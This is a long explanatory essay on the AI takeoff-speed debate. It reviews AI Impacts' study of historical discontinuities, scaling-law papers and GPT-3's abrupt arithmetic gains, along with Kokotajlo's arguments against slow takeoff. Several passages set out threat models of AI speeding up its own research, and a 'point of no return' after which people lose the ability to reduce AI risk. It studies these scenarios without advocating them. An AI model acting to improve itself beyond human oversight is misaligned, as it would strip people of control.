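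The data give very different starting probabilities for a fast AI takeoff, depending on the question. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or 1% in a decade, but such jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Suppose, as a simplification, that a fast takeoff means passing human level in a jump of this kind. To reach the 30% that Christiano gave fast takeoff in 2018, someone who starts at 1% would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 42, compared with only about 2.6 for someone who starts at 14%. The 14% figure suits the debate better, because the question is how AI will get past a certain level of ability, not whether something abrupt will happen in a certain decade. It is probably too high, since the trends were not a random sample, but it makes a fast takeoff much easier to believe in than the yearly rate does.

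Measuring jumps in years is also a problem in fast-moving fields. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a factor of about a thousand. In the discussion under Sempere's post, one commenter imagined that the United States had secretly been running a Manhattan Project-scale AI project for five years, at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power, this ten-thousandfold leap would amount to slightly less than four years of progress. The commenter took this as a reason to think large jumps in AI investment were unlikely. It also means that AI Impacts' method would not register the leap, though almost everyone would call it sudden.

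The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends heavily on which curve is fitted to earlier ships. The 400-year figure is based on exponential growth. But British warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the jump was only 11 or 13 years. Even so, it would be odd to conclude that a ship about five times as heavy as any before it was unsurprising.

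Another participant in the same discussion thought the distinction was nearly useless for AI risk, because with enough hindsight someone can always find a measure on which progress was smooth. The participant suggested asking how sudden the effects were for outsiders, and whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth measures and had still found 12 big jumps. His reply defends his count but doesn't refute the point about outsiders. Progress that AI researchers had watched for years could still surprise a government that does not follow their work.

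The gap between loss and abilities also limits what we can extrapolate from past AI progress. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a straight line on a graph of perplexity, a measure closely related to loss, does not show when a model becomes dangerous.

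Finally, AGI may not be comparable to the technologies in the study, such as ships and bridges. AI Impacts deliberately left out jumps from zero, since the first example of anything is infinitely far above the previous trend. It argued in 2018 that an important new invention would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That makes the omission reasonable for past inventions, but none of the technologies in the study could do the research needed to improve itself. Christiano and Yudkowsky were still arguing in 2021 about which technologies AI resembles. A reader who thinks self-improvement makes AI a special case can accept every result in the study without expecting a slow takeoff.

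### What people could have known in 2018

AI Impacts published the nuclear case on 31 December 2014, and Grace described it alongside superconductors nine days later. In August 2015, AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for further examples, saying it knew of "two good examples (and one moderate example)". Hsu (2015) reported the same two large jumps in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, an article for *Discover* magazine. The page offering the reward still gave that count after an update in September 2017.

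A footnote on AI Impacts' page of 23 February 2018 lists nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes" as the cases behind the page's count of about five verified jumps. Only the first two are among the ten large, robust jumps in the 2020 results. The aeroplane jump was 19 years in the final results. The land speed record, which includes the rocket cars, had no jump of ten years unless one split it into several trends.

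Readers of the 2018 arguments therefore saw a short list of examples and got the impression that a long search had found very little. AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low". This was evidence for continuity, but the list was still missing eight of the ten largest clear jumps.

The rest of the research came too late to influence the people who changed their minds in 2018 and 2019. AI Impacts (2019) published its methodology in June 2019 and then revised the older cases for consistency. It was still releasing case studies in February 2020, including the one on altitude records. The final results appeared about eleven weeks after the scaling-law paper and six weeks before GPT-3. The LessWrong users who praised the 2018 essays in December 2019 could not have read the final results.

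Grace is the only person found who said the finished study changed her mind, and it made her less inclined to expect continuity. She wrote that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but by 2020 she thought the team's searches had not been very effective.

Some readers may not have remembered her correction. One reader returned to the post about two years later and was surprised by how many jumps it contained. The reader had remembered it as showing that jumps hardly ever happen, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception.

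## The scaling-law experiments and when they became known

While AI Impacts was studying ships, bridges and explosives, machine learning researchers were training many models of different sizes and measuring their errors, which produced a much better record of how AI improves. The best-known paper, by OpenAI, came out in January 2020, too late to explain why people changed their minds in 2018 and 2019. But a team at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar measurements in December 2017, two months before Christiano's essay, so publication dates alone can't rule out the evidence-driven account. It also matters who knew about the Baidu results and what they concluded from them.

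### Baidu's measurements of 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how a model's error falls as its training data grows. They covered machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they trained leading model designs on samples of the data, each about twice as large as the one before, with the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each sample they looked for the model size with the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The project used about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many machines.

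Once a model had enough data to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of training data, a is a constant, and the exponent b sets how quickly the error falls. Multiplying the data by ten always cuts the error by the same percentage. For models that predict the next word, b was about 0.066, so ten times the data cut the error by about 14%. For speech recognition it was about 0.30, so ten times the data halved the error.

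Better designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Two very different kinds of word-prediction network had almost the same exponent, and Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed it. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI lacks one key insight and will take off when somebody finds it, since the new designs they tried brought only a one-time gain. But they could only test existing designs, so their results don't rule out a larger effect from an insight nobody has had yet.

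Hestness and colleagues concluded that engineers could use the curves to find faults in a model, decide whether more data was worth collecting, and estimate hardware needs. They did not discuss AGI or takeoff.

The paper was easy to find. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, described it in his newsletter, *Import AI*, on 25 December 2017 and called it a further sign that computing power would become as strategic as data (Clark, 2017). In March 2018 the blog post *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018) recommended it to a wider audience and suggested that it could affect some companies' strategies. Clark's item is the only pre-2020 discussion found from anyone close to the AI safety community, and he did not connect the result with takeoff.

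Christiano's argument about investors assumed that an AI built with half the money would not be much worse. Baidu's exponent implies that halving a word-prediction model's training data raises its error by only about 5%. Christiano could have cited this to support his assumption, at least for this kind of error, but he relied on investors' incentives instead. Either he did not know the result or he did not think he needed it.

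### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Baidu's curves described error as a function of data. In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, brought data and model size into one formula. At its core is the sum

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is now the number of training examples and m the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The team tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, varying the size of the models by a factor of at least 4,000 and the amount of data by a factor of 32 or 64.

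They could also typically predict a full-size model's error to within 5% from models with a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on an eighth of the data. This is relevant to another of Christiano's assumptions, that investors can tell in advance what a cheaper system will be able to do. By late 2019 investors could have estimated such a system's error quite well, but the error is only part of what they would want to know.

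OpenAI's study covered a far wider range. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also varied the networks' depth and width, the length of text a model could see at once, and the number of examples it processed at each step. For a model held back only by compute, they found

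L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. To calculate the loss, they took the probability that the model had given to the token that really came next, took minus its natural logarithm, and averaged the result over many tokens.

Using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The table applies the formula to five budgets. Its last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right token.

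| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute and showed no sign of levelling off. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and kept the number of parameters the same.

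"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that the curve had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Its formulas contradicted one another at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, so nobody could have trusted them much beyond the last row of the table. The paper also had no theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to say when they would fail.

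*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020) extended the work to images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. It added a constant to the formula for the loss, to represent the part of the loss that no model can remove. With this constant, the power law fitted all these domains, with steeper exponents than for language. For images, the compute exponent was between 0.10 and 0.19. The paper came out after GPT-3, so it could not have influenced anyone in 2018 or 2019.

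In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, so that ten times the compute would train a model five times the size on only twice the data. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey, notes that Hoffmann and colleagues revisited this result in 2022. Their recipe, which they used to train a model called Chinchilla, increases size and data at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the discrepancy. The general form of the law held up, but the recommended split between model size and data turned out to depend on details of how researchers ran and fitted the experiments.

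By 2025, researchers had fitted similar formulas to translation, vision, recommendation systems and several newer kinds of language model. Dario Amodei, who had guided the 2020 work at OpenAI and later became head of Anthropic, still relied on scaling laws in early 2026. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about scaling in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the laws for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had continued to hold. He saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a comparable law for reinforcement learning.

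### What people at OpenAI knew earlier

Kaplan and colleagues had their results well before January 2020. They wrote in a footnote that the work by Rosenfeld's team appeared after their own was complete, which suggests they finished around September 2019. They also thanked Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for discussions and comments on drafts. So at least two people who were influential in the takeoff debate knew of the results before the public did.

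September 2019 is still 19 months after Christiano's essay, though about three months before LessWrong users credited that essay with changing their minds.

A looser belief in scaling is older than the paper. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said he had formed this view gradually between 2014 and 2017. In his first AI job, on speech recognition at Baidu, he tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and the results improved very consistently. He assumed at first that this was peculiar to speech. Then Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him that models "just want to learn", and he later saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota.

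Hestness and colleagues mention that Amodei's speech team had already reported power-law gains from extra data in 2016, which gives some independent support to the early part of this story.

The later dates are less certain. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said he had set out his view in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever new techniques matter much less than seven other things in training, including raw compute, the amount and breadth of the data, and a goal that remains useful at any scale. But he also recalled that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI didn't release that model until June 2018. He may have meant that the model already existed inside the company. If he meant its release, he wrote the document after Christiano's essay.

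Amodei's confidence seems to have come even later. He told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance it would lead where he hoped. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and a group of colleagues were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that he had a strong hunch by about 2017 and detailed measurements for language two years later.

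Two people published conversations with Amodei in July 2017, so we don't have to rely on his memory for what he thought about takeoff at the time of the hunch. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he said that AGI might need only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling". In that case, he thought, it would arrive sooner, people would have less time to prepare, and the risk would be much higher. This conclusion is about when AGI would arrive, not how abruptly.

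Amodei discussed takeoff in the other conversation, Wiblin's (2017) interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said he preferred the term AGI to superintelligence because "no one knows whether a machine will rocket past human level or not". So a leading believer in scaling, who also worked on AI safety, had no settled view on takeoff. This is limited evidence, since he was only one person and his belief in scaling may have been too much of a hunch to support a firm conclusion. But if scaling pointed clearly towards slow takeoff, Amodei was better placed than almost anyone to notice.

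Christiano may also have known about this belief. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, so the two probably discussed scaling in the months before "Takeoff speeds". Any such conversations could have made Christiano more confident, but they are unlikely to have given him his view, because his 2014 post already pointed towards it and Max Daniel remembered recognising Christiano's position by mid-2016.

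Outside OpenAI, few people seem to have shared Amodei's expectations. Gwern wrote in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the continued benefits of scale in GPT-3 had surprised most people, including him. So for most of the field, strong evidence for scaling arrived in 2020.

### From falling loss to slow takeoff

Even a researcher who saw all these results in time could infer slow takeoff from them only by making several more assumptions, most of which the experiments did not test.

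The formula relates loss to compute, while takeoff happens over time. A developer who suddenly spends a thousand times as much on training as anyone before can cut the loss by 29% in one step and still follow the law. Christiano's argument about investors was meant to rule out such leaps, since somebody should already have paid for the systems in between. Kaplan's formula supports his argument, because a model with half the compute has a loss only about 3.5% higher. The systems in between would therefore exist and be nearly as good at predicting text.

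Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful language tasks. They compared loss to the size of the economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which inventions produced it, and warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

A model could suddenly acquire a skill with almost no visible change in the average loss that Kaplan and colleagues plotted. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on some skill, such as following an argument, and that when a model acquires it, its typical probability of getting those tokens right jumps from 12% to 89%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varied by about this much between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

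Henighan and colleagues tested part of this step by retraining image-generating models to classify images. Larger models had lower classification error, and this relationship also followed a power law. Classification kept improving even among the largest models, whose loss on generating images had almost levelled off. This supports the case for continuity, because an ability improved as smoothly as the loss had, although someone who tracked only the loss would have thought that progress was nearly over.

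Researchers also tested models on mathematics problems harder than those in training. Performance on these depended almost entirely on how well a model did on the training problems, and larger models had no further advantage. Increasing model size therefore produced no sudden leap in generalisation, at least on algebra, arithmetic and similar exercises at that scale.

These are narrow tests. Amodei, who had seen many more models, told Patel in 2023 that specific abilities are very hard to predict and sometimes appear abruptly. He added that a model's probability of answering a sum correctly may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it gets the sum right. Progress would then look continuous to a researcher who measures these probabilities, but sudden to everyone else.

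None of the four papers measured whether better models were more useful, and usefulness can depend on a threshold. Amodei said in 2017 that self-driving cars that were 99.9% safe had existed for almost a decade, but that people would need 99.999% before trusting them on the road. If driving errors fell with data at the rate Baidu found for speech, that hundredfold cut in failures would take about five million times as much data. The car would get steadily safer as the data grew, but most of its value would come when it reached 99.999%.

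This could favour slow or fast takeoff, depending on the product. A driver-assistance system that makes mistakes can still be worth buying, and Christiano expected intermediate systems of this kind. A driverless car is worth little until it is safe enough. An AI that does research might resemble either, since a person can correct its mistakes in some research tasks but not in others.

The experiments also did not measure economic impact. Amodei said in 2026 that he expected AI to spread through the economy extremely fast but not instantly, because companies have to go through legal checks, change security permissions and rewrite old software. Such delays make AI's economic impact more gradual, but they could also produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition if AI became overwhelmingly powerful before most companies had finished adopting it.

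### A power law can accompany an explosion

The most important thing the scaling-law experiments left out, for the takeoff debate, is AI improving AI. People designed and ran all of the experiments, and the models did nothing to speed up the next round. Yudkowsky's case for fast takeoff was about what happens once AI systems speed up AI research.

Such feedback could occur while the loss kept following Kaplan's scaling law. For example, if the first tenfold increase in compute took a year, and each increase produced AI good enough to halve the time needed for the next, compute would grow as dC/dt = k × C^1.3, where an exponent of 1 would mean ordinary exponential growth.

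| Compute, compared with the start | Months since the previous row | Months since the start | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 89% |
| 100 | 6 | 18 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 21 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 56% |

These points lie on a straight line when loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, even though compute approaches infinity as month 24 nears. Limits on chip production and electricity would prevent this long before then, but a researcher who knew only the scaling law would have no warning of the acceleration.

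AI could also drive this feedback through better software, without any new chips. Under Kaplan's exponent, a training method that lowers the loss by 5% at every scale is equivalent to using about 2.8 times the compute. An AI that found one such improvement every month would raise effective compute more than 200,000-fold in a year.

The small exponent can also support slow takeoff. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by only 11%, and if abilities improve just as modestly, AI may not speed up research enough to keep the process accelerating. Which of these effects is stronger depends on how much faster research goes for each reduction in loss. Neither Baidu nor OpenAI measured that in these papers, so believers in slow and fast takeoff could each make their own assumptions about it.

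For this reason, the scaling laws should have changed most people's views only slightly. A Bayes factor of 1.2, for instance, would raise a 30% belief in slow takeoff to 34%. The factor would be larger for someone who expected a fast takeoff because they thought AI design was missing an insight, since Baidu and OpenAI both found that design mattered much less than scale. The factor would be close to 1 for someone who expected a fast takeoff because of recursive self-improvement.

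## GPT-3's gains and how takeoff writers read them

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, four months after its scaling-law paper. It gave outsiders their first good evidence of how a model's abilities change as its loss falls smoothly, a question the scaling-law experiments had mostly left open. Average scores rose steadily, but some individual skills appeared abruptly, so both sides of the takeoff debate could cite the results as support. Most people who reacted in 2020 and 2021 were more interested in how soon AGI would arrive than in how fast takeoff would be.

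### Eight models and some arithmetic

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models of similar design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The largest, GPT-3, was ten times the size of any comparable earlier model. In the "few-shot" tests, a model reads solved examples, such as 50 sums with their answers, and then answers a new question without further training.

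Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose smoothly with model size. The table gives few-shot scores, in percent, for two broader tests and three kinds of addition. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the analogies come from an American college entrance exam.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE | Analogies | 2-digit sums | 3-digit sums | 5-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 30.5 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 |
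| 350 million | 56.2 | 40.4 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 42.8 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 48.4 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 51.9 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.05 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 9.30 |

The 13-billion-parameter model got 56% of the two-digit sums right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got all of them. That gap is less abrupt than it looks, because the larger model is more than 13 times the size and OpenAI trained no models of intermediate size. The score rose more steeply between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, going from 12% to 56% with slightly less than a doubling in size. Someone who had seen results from only the six smallest models would probably have predicted about 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

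The size of the jump also depends on how many solved examples the prompt includes. With one example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73% on two-digit sums, and with none it scored 15%. Some skills did not appear even in the largest model, which could reverse the letters of a word less than 0.5% of the time.

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers to the three-digit addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the problems and found only 17. It also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

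### Real jumps or harsh marking?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of cases from several companies' models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did substantially better.

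One of their cases shows that developers could badly misjudge the effect of scale. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can identify if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design and about eight times the compute, which showed that more scale was enough.

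A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets all L digits of an answer right with probability p^L. The table applies this to five-digit answers.

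| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

In this example, the number of digits the model gets wrong falls by the same amount at each step, from four to zero. But two thirds of the gain in fully correct answers comes in the last step.

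Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. A short test can miss accuracy this low. A model that gets each of five digits right 16% of the time will get the whole answer right about once in 10,000 attempts, so it has roughly an 82% chance of scoring zero on 2,000 questions.

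Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92% of the jumps reported there occurred under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump because it only counts which option the model rates highest. With two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% confidence in the right one goes from no marks to full marks. When they scored Google's LaMDA models on their stated probabilities instead, the jumps they checked disappeared. They also produced jumps in image networks, where none had been known, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

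This explains many of the reported cases, but probably not all of GPT-3's improvement at two-digit sums. If the answers have two digits, the p^L formula and the scores in OpenAI's table imply that the chance of getting each digit right rose from 30% to 34% to 74% in the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. If the answers have three digits, it rose from 45% to 49% to 82%. Most of the jump remains either way. The check is rough because carrying makes the digits depend on one another.

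Wei and colleagues considered harsh marking in 2022 and called it an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared in classification tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores had not yet risen. This supports Schaeffer's side, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer's work had fully ruled out emergence.

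Du and colleagues tested this more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored models at many points during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using accuracy and two measures based on the probabilities the models gave to each option. All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. So scoring by probabilities instead of accuracy does not always remove the threshold.

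Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but rises steadily under a finer measure. For takeoff, the answer depends on who is affected. A researcher who tracks wrong digits can see arithmetic improving before the model gets whole answers right, and may have time to prepare. A company that needs correct invoice totals gets little from a model that averages one wrong digit per total, so the progress it sees will be closer to the pass-or-fail score. Schaeffer's result therefore supports continuity in models' abilities more than in their practical value. It also helps with warning only if somebody knows beforehand which finer measure to watch.

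### Predicting abilities from loss, 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores the way scaling laws predict loss, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

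Predictions work better when researchers hold more things fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their size and architecture differ. It adds that choosing a scoring method carefully removes some, but not all, of the irregularity in task scores.

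The condition about data seriously limits takeoff forecasts, because developers change their data between generations of models. There may be other exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that models with nearly identical loss could differ substantially on tasks. Further training after the main run, for example on following instructions, can also change a model's scores a great deal without changing the main run's compute.

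The usual method for forecasting a model's task scores assumes that each score depends only on the model's average loss and follows an S-shaped curve as that loss falls. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) rejects both assumptions as too rigid and trains a network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. Using token losses makes sense if a skill affects only a few tokens, because learning it then barely changes the average.

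Whether abilities emerge suddenly was still an open question in late 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as contested. Christiano's argument assumed that investors could tell what a cheaper system would be able to do. They can now do this only for some tasks under controlled conditions, which is much less than his argument requires.

### Reactions to GPT-3

People who already expected continuous progress could fit GPT-3 into their view fairly easily. Average scores had risen smoothly, the loss had stayed close to the power law, and weaker models had come first, including GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and later models from other developers with up to 17 billion. But none of the reactions found from 2020 and 2021 came from someone who had moved towards slow takeoff because of GPT-3.

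Christiano's and Grace's essays had already moved Rohin Shah strongly towards continuity when he summarised the GPT-3 paper for his newsletter. He picked out arithmetic as the most striking result and described the score on two-digit sums as a jump, but he did not discuss takeoff. He wrote that he had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on varied enough tasks could produce general reasoning, and that GPT-3 was a powerful demonstration of this. The worry that networks might come to pursue goals of their own rests partly on the premise that they can learn to reason generally, and he thought GPT-3 gave that premise some support. He made clear that it was not evidence of networks searching for ways to reach such goals. His main criticism was that a model should not need 50 examples to work out that the task is addition.

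A reader of that summary did connect GPT-3 with takeoff, and took it as evidence for Yudkowsky's long-standing argument that the range of human intelligence is narrow, so an improving AI would pass through it quickly. On the analogies, the average college applicant scored 57%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly below that, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored well above it. The reader guessed that one standard deviation among applicants was about 10 percentage points, which would mean that a single step in model size had raised the score by one standard deviation.

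The observation is right, but it does not show a jump. For each tenfold increase in size, the score on analogies rose by about 11 points between the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, and by about 10 points between that model and GPT-3, so progress stayed about as steady through the human range. At that rate, going from two standard deviations below the average applicant to two above would require nearly a ten-thousandfold increase in size. How long that takes depends on how fast developers can pay for it.

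Other reactions, including Max Daniel's passing mention in July 2020, were about when AGI would arrive. One reader thought the next decade would be very exciting and listed reasons to doubt repeated predictions that deep learning would soon stop improving. A blogger who read the paper closely thought the results mattered to people who care about benchmark scores, but had trouble seeing much significance beyond that.

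GPT-3 therefore seems to have changed views mainly on how soon AGI would come. The sample is small, and anyone who became more confident in continuity would have had little reason to say so. But the few who applied GPT-3 to takeoff mostly thought it was evidence against a slow one. Sempere suspected that GPT-3 was itself a discontinuity, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, used it to argue that takeoff would be fairly fast.

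### Kokotajlo's argument from short timelines

In a forum comment, Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out a year apart, each significantly better than the last. If progress looked like that as AI entered the human range, he argued, AI would cross the range quickly. But these steps were expensive. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and no company could keep making its models a hundred times larger every year or so for long.

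His other argument is stronger. He gave it most fully in a comment on the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose human-level AGI arrives in 2030. If takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, output should double during 2029, and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. Growth should probably be speeding up by 2021.
2. In 2021, growth was not speeding up and did not look as if it was about to.
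3. So AGI by 2030 and slow takeoff are hard to believe together, and anyone who finds both plausible has to lower at least one of them.

Kokotajlo thought that Christiano agreed with this much, and would say that AGI within ten years probably meant a fast takeoff. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra mostly concluded that AGI was further away, while Kokotajlo, who had separate reasons for expecting it soon, mostly concluded that takeoff would not be slow. His reasons came from Cotra's forecasting model, which estimates how much more compute AGI would need with today's ideas. He thought it much more likely than Christiano did that a millionfold increase or less would be enough.

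In an invented example, two people draw different conclusions from the same observation. Both think slow takeoff is 70% likely, regardless of when AGI arrives, but one puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20% and the other at 80%. They agree on how likely growth as ordinary as today's would be in each case: 10% if AGI is less than ten years away and takeoff is slow, 90% if AGI is that close and takeoff is fast, and 100% if AGI is further away.

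| Belief | Expects AGI later | Expects AGI soon |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years, before considering growth | 20% | 80% |
| AGI within ten years, afterwards | 8% | 58% |
| Slow takeoff, before considering growth | 70% | 70% |
| Slow takeoff, afterwards | 66% | 42% |

Someone whom GPT-3 moved from the left column to the right would think slow takeoff much less likely, even if the scores had no direct bearing on takeoff speed. GPT-3 could therefore shift views towards fast takeoff by changing people's timelines.

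Growth under a slow takeoff can stay close to normal until shortly before AGI arrives, so the claim that it should have been speeding up by 2021 goes too far. If AI output triples every year, as in the earlier example of a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test, world output is growing by only 6% a year three years before the first human-level machine. Ordinary growth in 2021 was therefore only weak evidence against a slow takeoff to AGI in 2030. If the 10% in the example becomes 60%, the person who expects AGI soon lowers their belief in slow takeoff only from 70% to 63%. The argument gets stronger each year that AGI comes closer and growth stays normal.

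Kokotajlo also argued from markets. If a large but affordable increase in compute would produce something extremely powerful with existing ideas, investors should already be racing to fund it. If they are not, they have missed the opportunity, and the first project to invest heavily could gain a long lead. This reverses Christiano's argument about investors. GPT-3 slightly supports Kokotajlo's argument, since OpenAI made it ten times the size of the largest previous comparable model in one step, using mostly public methods. But GPT-3 still failed most five-digit sums, so this step fell far short of giving OpenAI a decisive lead.

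A participant in the discussion noted that this differed from the fast takeoff they associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which a small team finds the last piece of deep mathematics that everyone else lacks. In Kokotajlo's version, people already have what they need and only have to decide to spend the money. Kokotajlo replied that he had always read Bostrom and Yudkowsky in roughly his own way. Whichever reading is right, scaling laws are a problem for the version that depends on missing mathematics but fit Kokotajlo's, so a believer in fast takeoff could accept everything OpenAI had measured and change only the reason for the jump.

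He also thought so many others had moved away from the older view of AI risk because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano kept publishing detailed posts, so Christiano was winning "by default". He suspected some optimism bias as well, but his explanation did not involve new evidence. He partly blamed himself, because he had thought of writing a long reply to the 2018 essays and never did.

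### Whether economic growth is the right test

Kokotajlo also doubted that Christiano's test measured the right thing. Seven months after GPT-3, he argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could come years before growth speeds up.

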